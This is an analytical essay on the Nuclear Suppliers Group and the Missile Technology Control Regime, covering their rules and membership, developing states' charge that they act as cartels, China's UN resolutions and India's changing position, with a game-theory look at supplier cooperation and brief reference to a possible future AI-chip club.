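# Supplier cartels and outsider states: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and a future AI club

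## What the two groups control and how states stand towards them

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) are informal groups of exporting states. Their members agree which nuclear and missile goods are sensitive and on what terms to sell them, and each member applies those terms through its own export law. Neither group has its own treaty or a secretariat, and neither checks whether its members comply. The NSG first met in 1975 and has 48 members. The MTCR dates from 1987 and has 35. The United States and Russia belong to both groups, while China belongs only to the NSG.

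Many developing countries regard the groups as cartels that keep useful technology among those who already have it, while members regard them as security arrangements without which the trade would be unsafe. India has dealt with the groups as both an outsider and a member. Its 1974 nuclear test prompted the founding of the NSG, which exempted it from a central rule in 2008. India joined the MTCR in 2016, while its bid to join the NSG was still pending. Its route may be a useful precedent for states left outside a future AI club, a group of states that would control who gets advanced AI chips, models or permission to train such models.

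### The treaty bargain and the 1974 test

The nuclear rules start from the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested before 1967, and every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. Two of its articles place competing demands on exporters. Article III.2, printed in full in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), forbids parties to supply a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or using it, unless the material comes under safeguards. Safeguards are the accounting checks and inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Article IV recognises an inalienable right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment,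 materials and knowledge for it, so an exporter that refuses too much can be accused of breaking that article.

The NPT does not define "especially designed or prepared". Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen supplier states met in Vienna, chaired by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to settle what it meant. They drew up a "trigger list" of items whose export triggers a demand for safeguards. But the safeguards covered only the imported item and the material that passed through it, so a state outside the treaty could run an inspected foreign reactor next to an uninspected one of its own.

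India, which had not signed the NPT, exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. Reitmann, in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a brief for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, traces the plutonium to a reactor supplied by Canada and heavy water supplied by the United States. The reactor was not under any safeguards. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, a history based on British archives, says this was partly because Canada had agreed to the transfer before the IAEA existed.

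Washington wanted a new forum to deal with this because France, a major supplier, was outside the NPT and would not accept export rules tied to it. It invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany, and the seven met in London in 1975. They agreed fairly quickly on a list and on most conditions of sale, and the IAEA published their guidelines in February 1978. They failed to agree on the biggest question, which was whether to sell only to states under full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all the nuclear material in a country, not just its imports. Britain, Canada and the United States wanted this condition, but France refused. According to Stewart, the members chose to stop meeting after September 1977 rather than work on the other problems they knew about, and the full group did not meet again until 1991.

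### What the NSG controls

Iraq was the main reason the suppliers started meeting again. It was a party to the NPT, and it had run a secret weapons programme largely by buying ordinary industrial goods that no country controlled and using them to build items that were on control lists. Britain had faced a similar problem much earlier, in 1976, when it learned that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters. These electrical components have common industrial uses, but high-frequency versions also drive the centrifuges that enrich uranium. British officials had no suppliers' meeting where they could raise the matter, so they had to approach other manufacturing countries one by one, which took years.

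The NSG keeps two lists. The trigger list covers nuclear material, reactors and their equipment, and plants for enrichment, reprocessing, fuel fabrication and heavy water, together with the technology and software for all of these. Before selling anything on this list, a government must obtain the buyer's formal assurance that the goods will not be used for a nuclear explosive. The buyer must also protect them physically and impose the same conditions if it resells them. Exports for enrichment and reprocessing, the two routes to bomb material, carry further conditions. The dual-use list, adopted in 1992, covers goods that also have legitimate non-nuclear uses, such as certain valves, pumps and lasers. For these, the exporting government assesses the risk by considering whether the item suits the declared use, whether the buyer has a history of clandestine purchasing, and whether the buyer's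 country could prevent the goods from being diverted.

At the same 1992 meeting in Warsaw, the group settled the question France had blocked. France was by then joining the NPT, and the members made full-scope safeguards a condition of all significant new trigger-list exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. The rule shut India out because India would not open its weapons plants to inspectors. Although India has nuclear weapons, it counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty's 1967 cut-off. Two exceptions remained, one for exports essential to the safety of a reactor and one for supply agreements made before the rule. Russia claimed both for sales to India, and China claimed the second for reactors it sold to Pakistan. Reitmann reports that other members disputed these claims.

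NPT membership does not guarantee a sale either. Under a clause added to the guidelines in 1994 in response to Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, governments should approve a transfer only when satisfied that it will not contribute to proliferation, even if the buyer has signed all the relevant agreements.

### What the MTCR controls

No treaty forbids missiles in the way the NPT forbids new nuclear arsenals, so the MTCR has no legal basis comparable to Article III.2. *The MTCR at a Crossroads* (2022), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists this among the reasons outsiders question the regime's legitimacy. The G7 countries negotiated the arrangement in secret from 1983 and founded it in 1987 because they were worried about missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. In 1992 the members extended its purpose to cover missiles for chemical and biological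 weapons.

Category I covers the most sensitive goods: complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km, their major subsystems (stages, engines, guidance sets, re-entry vehicles) and the factories that make them. Members apply what the MTCR guidelines call "a strong presumption to deny" such exports, whatever the buyer's purpose. They may sell on rare occasions if the buyer's government gives binding undertakings, but they do not sell the factories at all.

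Applying the controls regardless of purpose affects civilian space programmes most. Satellite launchers fall into Category I because, as the MTCR explains, their technology is virtually identical to that of ballistic missiles. The members add that they do not mean to impede national space programmes, so long as those programmes could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction. Since the technologies are so similar, few launch programmes seem likely to meet that condition.

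Category II covers more items than Category I and controls them less strictly. It includes propellants, navigation instruments, test equipment and computers, as well as complete systems that can reach 300 km with a payload of less than 500 kg. Governments judge these exports case by case, and presume denial only if they think the goods are meant for delivering weapons of mass destruction.

The thresholds shape national export rules. In August 2026 the US Commerce Department eased its rules for drones, so many models with less than three hours' endurance no longer need a licence for most destinations. But it kept its missile-technology controls on any drone that can fly 300 km, according to Mondaq's *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export Controls For UAVs*. A government can also interpret the thresholds its own way. In July 2020 the United States decided to treat certain Category I drones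 slower than 800 km an hour as Category II, in part to sell more of them, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes. The other members could not overrule it, because the guidelines leave every transfer to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government.

### Licences and refusals

The same is true of nuclear goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group takes no collective decisions on licences and has no mechanism for limiting supply. Its members share the list and the conditions, which apply to exporters only once governments write them into law. In September 2026, for instance, the European Commission updated the EU's control list to match decisions that the NSG and two other supplier groups took in 2025, as The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* reported.

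Denial notices link the members' separate national decisions. When an NSG member refuses to license a dual-use export, it notifies the others, and any member that receives a request for the same transfer must consult the refusing government before approving it. MTCR members follow a similar "no-undercut" policy. Without these rules, a buyer could go from one supplier to the next until one agreed. According to NTI, a Washington security organisation, MTCR members also share refusals to ensure that nobody gains a trading advantage from them.

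According to the MTCR, members must consult each other before considering an export that another member has refused, but each government still makes its own decision. This duty is weaker than the ban on such sales that people often describe, though the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* does present the no-undercut provision as a means of preventing them. The system therefore depends on governments sharing information, and Reitmann finds that NSG members have been sharing less as relations between several of them have worsened.

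### Consensus and admission

Both groups decide everything by consensus, from the wording of a list entry to the admission of a new member. According to SIPRI, one member's objection is effectively a veto in the MTCR. The MTCR has no public rules of procedure. It relies instead on a compendium of past consensus decisions that only members can read, so applicants cannot look up the rules for handling their case.

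The NSG does publish the factors its members should consider. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints them from the group's own account of itself. An applicant should:

- be able to supply goods on the two lists, which includes goods in transit;
- adhere to the guidelines and act on them;
- have a domestic export control system, based in law, that gives effect to them;
- belong to the NPT, a regional nuclear-weapon-free-zone treaty or an equivalent agreement, comply with it fully and, "as appropriate", have full-scope safeguards in force;
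- support international efforts against the spread of weapons of mass destruction and their delivery vehicles.

These are factors "among others", not conditions. A state that meets all of them is not entitled to membership, and the text does not bar a state that fails one.

The MTCR's list is vaguer. According to the MTCR, its members "tend to consider" whether a newcomer would strengthen non-proliferation efforts, has shown a sustained commitment to them, and has effective export controls that it enforces. The list does not mention any treaty, which is the difference that matters for India, since it has never joined the NPT.

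### Four standings

A state can be a recipient under the rules, an adherent, an exempted state or a member. Moving from one status to the next mostly does not improve its access to goods.

Bangladesh is an ordinary recipient. It belongs to neither group, but it is an NPT party with all its nuclear material under safeguards, so Russia can sell it power reactors within the NSG's rules. It can apply to any supplier for dual-use and Category II missile goods, which are decided case by case, but it can expect a refusal on Category I. Like Bangladesh, Pakistan has no vote in either group. It also lacks both full-scope safeguards and an exemption, so the 1992 rule bars suppliers from sending it trigger-list items unless they claim one of the two exceptions.

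An adherent declares that it will follow a group's guidelines without joining. Kazakhstan, Cyprus, Estonia and Latvia are adherents to the MTCR and full members of the NSG, where Kazakhstan has voted since 2002. Adherence to the MTCR brings no vote and does not widen what a state can buy, because the guidelines apply equally to customers who are members and those who are not. Adherence to the NSG confers "no rights or privileges", although the members will take it into account if the state later applies to join. Some governments adhere because UN Security Council Resolution 1540 obliges every state to have export controls, and adopting a ready-made list saves them from writing one.

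India is the only exempted state. Since the NSG's decision of September 2008, suppliers may sell it trigger-list and dual-use goods for its civil facilities that are under IAEA safeguards, even though its military facilities remain closed to inspectors. Exemption is the only standing that changed what a state could buy. The NSG's chair consults India, which has undertaken to follow the group's guidelines but has no vote when the members amend them.

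India joined the MTCR as its 35th member on 27 June 2016. Membership does not entitle a state to technology from other members or oblige them to supply it, and the presumption against Category I exports applies between members as it does to everyone else. NSG members likewise give the same assurances as outside buyers when they import. India did gain access to meetings where it hears which exports other members have refused and why, and where, SIPRI reports, governments may share highly classified intelligence. Membership also brought India more work. *India's Membership of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Nayan and Kolås, 2016) points out that Indian licensing officials may now turn down an exporter because another member has already refused the same buyer. India also votes on every change to the guidelines and the list, and on every membership application. Because these decisions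 require consensus, no state can now join the MTCR without India's agreement.

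## The charge that supplier groups are cartels, and the suppliers' answer

Most of the states that complain about the supplier groups belong to neither. They speak mainly through the Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of mostly developing states that takes joint positions at NPT meetings. They criticize the NSG most because they can cite the NPT to support their case, whereas no treaty promises access to rockets.

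In economics, a cartel is a group of sellers who agree to limit supply, fix prices, divide up markets or keep rivals out. Critics of the supplier groups use the word more loosely. Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann (2025), in *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*, report that many NPT parties, particularly developing states, question the NSG's legitimacy and see it as a cartel that seeks to deny them nuclear technology. In their recent NPT papers, the Non-Aligned states complain that suppliers withhold things from them under rules they had no part in writing, but they do not accuse anyone of fixing prices.

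Their case rests on four claims: that the controls break the treaty, that a closed group makes rules for everyone else, that poor countries stay dependent as a result, and that suppliers excuse their friends. A state can accept one of these claims without the others, and the suppliers have much better answers to some than to others.

### The treaty right to nuclear technology

Article IV of the NPT recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", provided that parties use it in conformity with Articles I and II, in which they promise not to spread or acquire nuclear weapons. Developing states regard this right, and the promised "fullest possible exchange" of technology, as what they received for giving up the bomb. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), delivered at that year's NPT review conference, called the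 right part of the treaty's "grand bargain" and asked the conference to reject any restrictions on exchanges needed for peaceful uses.

The Non-Aligned Movement's working paper *Safeguards* (2025) sets out the reasoning more carefully. Under Article III, a non-nuclear-weapon state must accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. The paper argues that these inspections credibly assure other states that its programme is peaceful, as the treaty requires, so suppliers should stop restricting what they sell to a state that has accepted them. It also cites the part of Article III that requires safeguards to avoid hampering the parties' "economic or technological development". On this reading, full-scope safeguards are the only condition a supplier may set, and any further demand infringes the buyer's right.

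Suppliers answer that the right is conditional. They point out that Article III.2 obliges them to control exports, so export controls cannot in themselves be contrary to the treaty. The United States went further at the 2005 review conference, arguing that Article IV gives no state an unconditional claim to technology and that the supplier should assess whether a given project fits the treaty's non-proliferation aims. The text partly supports this view, because Article IV requires parties to facilitate exchange but does not oblige any particular state to sell any particular item, and the word "possible" leaves room for judgement. However, a supplier that refused everything would breach the duty to facilitate exchange on any reading.

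In practice the two sides disagree about a fairly narrow set of demands. One is the additional protocol, an optional agreement that gives IAEA inspectors more information and access to more places. The agency's board approved the model text in 1997, after Iraq and North Korea had hidden weapons work from inspectors. Without a protocol, the agency cannot confirm that a state has declared all its nuclear material. At the end of 2024, 182 states had full-scope safeguards and 142 of them also had a protocol in place.

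In *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), the Vienna Group of Ten, a caucus of supplier states, wants suppliers to require both full-scope safeguards and an additional protocol before any new sale of trigger-list goods to a non-nuclear-weapon state. Since 2011, however, the NSG's guidelines have required the protocol only for enrichment and reprocessing exports, and they accept a regional accounting system in its place, apparently to accommodate the joint inspectorate of Argentina and Brazil.

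Egypt rejected any such condition on cooperation when the UN Secretary-General collected states' views on peaceful uses in 2022. Brazil has called the protocol an unnecessary burden on states without nuclear weapons while nuclear-armed states do too little to disarm. The Non-Aligned Movement argues that nobody may legally turn a voluntary measure into an obligation.

Iraq is a serious problem for the Non-Aligned position. It ran its secret programme while it was an NPT party under safeguards, so the older full-scope safeguards did not give credible assurance. The critics are still right that the protocol is optional, and a supplier can say that it remains so, since a state may decline it and not buy an enrichment plant. But that freedom is of little use to a buyer when all the main sellers have agreed on the same condition, so the charge that they act as a cartel has some merit.

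The other dispute is over enrichment and reprocessing themselves. The Non-Aligned Movement claims a sovereign right to develop "the full national fuel cycle", which would include both. In *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference (4)* (2026), Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna made the same claim and accused a group of states of trying to "demonise" parts of the right. France argued in 2004 that the right extends only to non-sensitive items, a distinction Article IV does not make. But France also conceded that the NSG should review its balance, to avoid "unduly stringent" rules on equipment that is not sensitive. That would have given developing states easier access to ordinary nuclear goods if they accepted refusal on the dangerous ones, which the Non-Aligned states have never agreed to do.

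### Who writes the rules

The complaint about how the rules are made would apply even if every rule were sensible. At the 2026 conference the Non-Aligned states objected to "non inclusive and targeted export control regimes", and they have long held that states should deal with proliferation through agreements that all states negotiate and that apply to all of them. Saudi Arabia told the Secretary-General in 2022 that it opposed agreements made outside the NPT framework that make it harder for developing countries to get the technology they need.

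Formally, the NSG's guidelines commit only its members. Other states encounter them first as conditions of sale, and then as a model for the export laws that Security Council Resolution 1540 requires those states to adopt. In 2015 the group's chair counted 79 UN members that had adopted nuclear control lists and 15 outreach partners whose systems fully matched the NSG's. At their 2010 review conference, the NPT parties encouraged each other to "make use of multilaterally negotiated and agreed guidelines", which NSG members take as a reference to their own. The IAEA refers to the NSG guidelines in its model additional protocol. Maletta and colleagues conclude that the lists have become de facto international standards.

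Suppliers present the NSG's work as a public service. The IAEA publishes the guidelines and lists, and the NSG explains each change. Its chair visits applicants, suppliers outside the group and other interested states. Members revise the lists every year, which takes technical staff that many export control offices lack, and any government can use the result for free. Suppliers also often say that the NSG issues no licences, so a state that has been refused an export should take its complaint to the government that refused it. Maletta and colleagues agree that much of the criticism should be directed at individual states.

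They also doubt that a UN body could do better. One that worked by consensus would struggle even more than the NSG does to keep up with technology. If the NSG gave up consensus, its members would apply the guidelines less uniformly, since nothing binds them to follow a rule they voted against. This seems right about the technical lists, but it is a less persuasive reason to exclude outsiders from the discussion, because a state could attend and comment without a veto.

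The suppliers' position is also a little inconsistent. Members describe the guidelines as a voluntary arrangement among exporters when critics call them illegitimate, and as an international standard when they want other states to adopt them. Both descriptions are accurate, but if members want nearly every state to follow the guidelines, they need a better answer about who was consulted.

Some of the group's supporters accept part of this. Reitmann (2023), in an article for the European Leadership Network, says the NSG has long had an image problem among developing countries and has done too little about it. He proposes that the group publish its meeting dates, the agendas and national statements from its annual plenary, and a full list of the states that follow its guidelines from outside. These are modest requests, and they show how little an outsider can follow now. A government thinking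 of adopting the guidelines cannot easily find out which others have done so. Reitmann says a handful of states resisted earlier proposals of this kind, and he expects China and Russia to resist most. In some years since 2022, the members could not even agree on the public statement that normally follows their plenary.

The NPT parties decided in 1995 that they should promote transparency in nuclear export controls through dialogue among "all interested States party to the Treaty". The Zangger Committee, the older body that drew up the first trigger list, reminded the 2026 conference of that decision. Greater transparency would let outsiders understand the rules sooner, but it would not give them the say in the rules that the Non-Aligned states are asking for.

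### Development

In its 2026 statement, the Non-Aligned Movement said that undue restrictions on exports to developing countries persist, and warned suppliers against using nuclear safety and security as a pretext for more. It also said that the arrival of small modular reactors, which several countries are developing, must not create "new benchmarks" that put developing countries at a disadvantage. The fear is that suppliers will attach new conditions to each new generation of equipment.

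China makes a broader version of the argument in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses"* (2024). The paper derives the right to peaceful technology from a right to development, and denies that states earn it by meeting their non-proliferation obligations. Suppliers often say that they control a tiny share of world trade and refuse few applications. The ministry replies that this small share contains the most advanced equipment, and that refusals fall mostly on developing countries and "lock them at the low end" of the international division of labour. It gives no figures of its own to support this.

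Quilop makes a milder version of the charge in *A view from Southeast Asia*, written when Vietnam still hoped to have a nuclear power plant by 2020. He says customer countries strongly believe that the controls restrict trade unnecessarily, though he does not accuse suppliers of holding anyone back on purpose. Whether or not the belief is true, it makes it harder for countries with elected legislatures to pass laws that would stop sensitive goods from being re-exported or shipped onwards. The suppliers need those laws because smugglers use ports in countries that make no nuclear goods themselves. Reitmann notes that the network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which supplied Libya and North Korea, reportedly used more than 30 shipping points.

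Suppliers answer the development claim by saying that common rules make trade possible. Before a company can sell a reactor, its government must be satisfied that the buyer will not use it for a weapons programme, but that government will be reluctant to insist on inspections if a competitor can win the order by dropping them. When all the main suppliers ask for the same assurances, no government loses a sale by asking, and the buyer knows in advance what it will have to promise any of them. Under the NSG's guidelines, suppliers should also facilitate access to nuclear material for peaceful uses. Maletta and colleagues add that formal assurances between governments build trust, and that countries which adopt export controls seem to trade more in high technology afterwards, although this does not prove that the controls caused the increase.

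This argument works well for a country like Bangladesh, which is content to buy a power reactor from abroad. It is weaker for a state that wants to make its own fuel or build its own industry. Because of the NSG's 1994 clause on proliferation risk, such a state can meet every published condition and still not know whether it will get a licence. The clause may well be justified, given what Iraq did, but it makes trade less predictable.

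Suppliers also point to the help they fund. The IAEA's technical cooperation programme brings nuclear techniques to hospitals, farms and water authorities, and since 2010 a separate fund has collected extra money for such projects. In 2022 a group of NPT parties started a dialogue to bring in development agencies and private companies. The Non-Aligned states value the IAEA programme, which they call the main vehicle for transferring nuclear technology, and want it to have more, and more reliable, funding. But this aid does not resolve the complaint about dependence, because a radiotherapy machine does not reduce a country's need for foreign reactor fuel.

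### Equal treatment

The last claim is that suppliers relax their rules for states they like. Pakistan repeated its complaint in the Secretary-General's 2022 consultation that NSG members had given India special treatment. Before India joined the MTCR, a contributor to South Asian Voices, a regional security website, wrote that "a cartel of 48 countries" gave access only to like-minded states, even when they did not meet the cartel's own criteria.

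The Non-Aligned states that belong to the NPT make the opposite objection, that controls on some states are too weak. In 2026 they demanded a complete ban, "without exception or further delay", on nuclear transfers to states outside the treaty whose facilities are not under IAEA safeguards. They also said they were deeply concerned that some of these states could obtain nuclear material and expertise from nuclear-weapon states. They named no states, but the description fits India and Pakistan, which belong to the movement but could not join this statement because they are not NPT parties.

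So the movement accepts nuclear export controls but wants them to apply one test to every state. Under that test, a state that has joined the NPT and accepted full-scope safeguards could buy whatever it needs for peaceful purposes, and any other state would get nothing. The suppliers instead ask NPT parties for more than full-scope safeguards and ask India for less. A developing country that gave up the nuclear option in 1970 and then struggled to buy sensitive equipment has an understandable grievance when a state that tested a bomb receives an exemption.

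Pakistan and the South Asian Voices contributor understand equality differently from the Non-Aligned states. The contributor proposes that the NSG admit nuclear-armed states outside the NPT if their export laws meet its standards, and argues that Pakistan would then qualify. No reform could satisfy both groups of critics, because the Non-Aligned rule would take away India's exemption, while the contributor's proposal would extend similar treatment to Pakistan.

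Suppliers generally reply that the NSG does not discriminate by country and keeps no list of barred states. Reitmann calls the belief that members get preferential treatment a common misperception. He is right about trade between members, but his point does not answer the complaint about India. The 2008 decision names one country and gives it terms that no other has, so suppliers can defend it only by arguing that India's promises justified the exception.

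### The 2026 review conference

NPT parties review the treaty every five years. The eleventh review conference met in New York for four weeks in spring 2026 and ended on 22 May without an agreed document. According to the United Nations, its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had put forward four versions. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) cautiously attributes the failure to references to Iran's nuclear programme that the United States insisted on. Export controls do not seem to have been the obstacle.

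The suppliers were not satisfied with the draft's treatment of export controls either. In its closing remarks, the EU regretted that the references to the "essential role" of export controls and the supplier groups were not stronger (*EU Statement*, 2026). This suggests that the draft mentioned the groups but endorsed them less strongly than their members wanted. The parties adopted nothing, so their latest joint statement on the subject is still the vague 2010 sentence about agreed guidelines.

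### China's resolutions at the General Assembly

At NPT conferences one objection can sink a text. The UN General Assembly votes by majority, and since 2021 China has used it to make the critics' case. It has sponsored three resolutions under the title "Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security", which cover chemical and biological technology as well as nuclear. They do not oblige any state to change its controls. Support has grown each time:

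| Year | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 |
| 2022 | 94 | 53 | 28 |
| 2024 | 105 | 53 | 24 |

The number of opponents has not changed. Supporters gained 27 votes over the three rounds while abstentions fell by eight, so most of the growth came from higher turnout. China worked to win these votes. At a Beijing summit in September 2024, 53 African countries signed a joint declaration committing them to support the resolution. The totals therefore reflect both China's diplomacy and how strongly states feel about export controls, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

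In 2021 and 2022 the UN General Assembly noted with concern that undue restrictions on exports to developing countries "persist". Its *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024) called the restrictions "increasing" and singled out "unilateral coercive measures that violate international law" and attempts to impose them through non-proliferation arrangements. But the Assembly also asked less of the supplier groups. In 2022 it said that they should be open to participation by all states. In 2024 it asked only that they be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates", which their members decide.

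China's own demands shrank in the same period. In 2022 it asked for a universal framework negotiated in the General Assembly, and for a UN working group or expert group to promote peaceful uses. In its 2024 paper, it asked for neither. The only new step in the 2024 resolution is a suggestion that states might explore "formulating guiding principles as appropriate".

States' positions closely followed NSG membership in the recorded vote in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in November 2024. Of the 53 states that voted against the resolution, 40 were NSG members. Six of the group's 48 members voted in favour: China, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, South Africa and Brazil. Brazil had abstained in 2022 and chaired the NSG between the two votes. Argentina, another recent chair, moved from abstaining to voting against, and Mexico abstained.

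These exceptions make it harder to describe the NSG as a club of rich Western states. Argentina and Brazil both used their time in the chair to stress that controls should not hold back other countries' industrial development. The exceptions also make it harder to dismiss the cartel charge as an outsiders' misunderstanding, since South Africa and Brazil still vote with the critics even though they have read the confidential papers and attended the meetings.

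### Whether China's real target is chips

China is an unusual critic because it is one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states and a full member of the NSG. Its foreign ministry says that necessary export controls reduce security risks, that every state has a sovereign right to impose them, and that China's resolution shares the aims of the existing groups. It quotes the NSG's and the MTCR's guidelines in support. It directs its criticism at "a certain country" that it says wants to rebuild CoCom, the Cold War committee through which the United States and its allies kept technology from communist states.

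According to Maletta and colleagues, several governments and commentators see the resolutions mainly as an attempt to discredit the controls that the United States and like-minded states have placed on China's access to semiconductors, the machines that make them and quantum computers. The United States justifies these controls by pointing to China's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to pass civilian technology to the armed forces. But American officials have also described export controls as a way to stay ahead of other countries in key technologies, which makes the controls easier for China to criticize. In December 2022, China took its complaint about the chip controls to the World Trade Organization.

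The timing only partly fits the chip explanation. Washington introduced its broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022, ten months after the first resolution, although it had been restricting sales to the Chinese company Huawei since 2019. China's voting power is better evidence for the explanation. The NSG decides by consensus, so China can already block any change to the nuclear lists without the General Assembly. But it has no vote on American chip controls and doesn't belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the supplier group whose lists cover electronics. Changes in the text also support the explanation, since the language has become harsher on unilateral measures and milder on the groups themselves.

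That would explain why China sponsors the resolutions, but not why a hundred other states vote for them, since few of those states are trying to buy the machines that make advanced chips. Cuba and Iran have used the debates to attack American and European sanctions. Others remember how hard it was to get vaccines and the technology to make them during the Covid-19 pandemic, a dispute that has also soured talks under the biological weapons treaty. The Non-Aligned complaint about nuclear supply is decades older than any chip war. Suppliers who reply only that Beijing is behind the resolutions do not answer these states' complaints.

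The Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its 81st session, which opened in September 2026. The disarmament committee voted in the first week of November in 2024, so it would probably vote on any new text around the same time in 2026.

### India's change of position

For most of the NPT's history India was among the loudest critics. It refused to sign because the treaty allowed five states to keep nuclear weapons and forbade them to everyone else. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, who became foreign minister that year, called this "nuclear apartheid". Indian officials referred to the NSG and the MTCR as technology denial regimes. India also took the argument to the General Assembly long before China did, sponsoring resolutions on science, technology and disarmament during the 1990s and early 2000s. These urged states to negotiate universally acceptable, non-discriminatory guidelines for transfers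 of dual-use goods, which is close to what China was asking for in 2022.

India has abstained on all three of China's resolutions. But when the committee voted separately on parts of the 2024 text, India voted against keeping the paragraph about undue and increasing restrictions, and against the one that encourages further dialogue and possible guiding principles. On both it sided with the United States, Japan and the European members of the NSG, and against most of the Non-Aligned Movement. This may be partly because India, as China's rival, did not want to strengthen a Chinese initiative. But by then India had also joined the MTCR and was asking to join the NSG, so it had less to gain from a resolution against export controls than it had in the 1990s.

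## Whether the controls protect sales or security

The economic definition of a cartel, unlike the political charge, can be checked against what the suppliers do about output, prices, customers and new producers. A group formed for security would also restrict some sales, so a refusal alone proves little. Which buyers the suppliers refuse, and whether they profit from refusing, matter more.

### Two suppliers and a risky buyer

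Suppose two countries can each sell a reprocessing plant to a buyer that would use it to make a bomb. The seller gains 6 from the sale. Each supplier loses 5 if the buyer gets the bomb, whoever made the sale, because both then face another nuclear-armed state. If both offer, each has an even chance of winning the order, so each can expect 3 − 5 = −2. If only one offers, it gets 6 − 5 = 1 and the other loses 5. If both refuse, each gets 0.

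| | B offers | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A offers | A −2, B −2 | A +1, B −5 |
| A refuses | A −5, B +1 | A 0, B 0 |

A does better by offering, whatever B does. If B offers, A loses 2 instead of 5, and if B refuses, A gains 1 instead of nothing. B is in the same position, so both offer and each loses 2, although neither would have lost anything if both had refused. A supplier that refuses on principle cannot fix this alone, since it loses the order and still faces the bomb. The two need an agreement and a way to know that the other is keeping it, and the rule against undercutting another member's refusal is meant to meet that need.

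The result depends on how the harm from the bomb compares with the value of the order. If the bomb did 8 units of harm to each supplier instead of 5, a lone seller would lose 2 overall, so neither supplier would want to sell as long as it trusted the other to refuse. Suppliers in that position need reassurance more than punishment, which may be part of why the NSG can work without penalties. Cooperation is harder when the order is worth more to the seller than the harm it expects to suffer, for instance because the buyer is far away and threatens somebody else.

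A price cartel has the same structure. Suppose two companies want to sell to one customer, and the sale earns a profit of 10 at the price they have agreed on or 8 at a lower price. If both keep to the agreed price, each can expect 5. If only one undercuts, it gets 8 and the other gets nothing. If both undercut, each can expect 4. Again, each is tempted to undercut, but both do worse if both do it. So critics are right that the no-undercut rule looks like a cartel's rule, but any group that wanted to limit a dangerous trade would need a similar one.

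Under their agreement, the companies still make the sale and charge the customer more. The two countries instead give up an order worth 6 and gain only safety, which they share with the buyer's neighbours. They would also have no reason to refuse a buyer that only wanted electricity, because with no bomb to fear, each could expect 3 from offering and nothing from refusing.

The same payoffs can arise for a less innocent reason. Suppose the buyer is harmless but would use the plant to make its own reactor fuel, and each supplier would lose 5 in later fuel sales as a result. The suppliers would again agree not to sell, but the agreement would now protect their industry from a new competitor. Anyone who sees only the refusal cannot tell whether it protects security or sales.

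### Where suppliers compete and where they do not

*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) has the fullest data. It identifies the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants from 1939 to 2014. Gheorghe calls the NSG a highly effective cartel, meaning that great powers use it to stop suppliers from competing to sell the goods that lead to a bomb, not that it fixes prices.

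Her data on output support a narrow version of the charge. Before 1975, suppliers sold enrichment and reprocessing technology with few restrictions. This trade collapsed after the NSG began, and the few exports since 1991 have gone to states that already had such plants. Reactor sales continued under safeguards but also became rarer. The NSG probably caused little of that decline, because the suppliers never agreed to hold back reactors, and the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 put many buyers off.

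Members of the NSG cannot veto each other's exports, and they have not completely banned sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants. Gheorghe describes stricter rules, under which a single member's opposition stops a transfer, and says the members agreed after 1991 to ban sales of these plants. Sales still fell, so pressure from Washington probably did more to reduce them than the wording of the rules.

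The guidelines set the safeguards a buyer must accept but do not mention prices, leaving sellers free to compete on cost, design and credit. Gheorghe finds that the reactor market stayed more competitive than the market for enrichment and reprocessing, and that a state with no nuclear plants could still play reactor sellers off against each other. Governments also seek customers. Maletta and colleagues report that the United States has 25 nuclear cooperation agreements covering 49 countries, and that it intends these to serve its economic interests as well as its foreign policy. Sellers trying to keep reactors scarce would be unlikely to open so many markets.

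The suppliers have not divided up the customers either, although the Cold War blocs did some of that for political reasons. The Soviet Union preferred to help Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Poland, and put off Romania when it asked for power reactors. But Romania then got the British and French to compete for its business, and bought a British research reactor in 1966. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was negotiating to supply power plants to Finland and Japan.

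The choice of early members also differs from what a price cartel would be expected to do. Stewart reports that the founders considered Australia and left it out, because inviting one uranium seller would have meant inviting South Africa, Niger and Gabon too. A group trying to raise uranium prices would have needed all four. Price-fixing sellers also do not usually consider admitting their customers, but in November 1975 the founders discussed bringing in developing "customer" countries, possibly including India and Pakistan. They made no decision.

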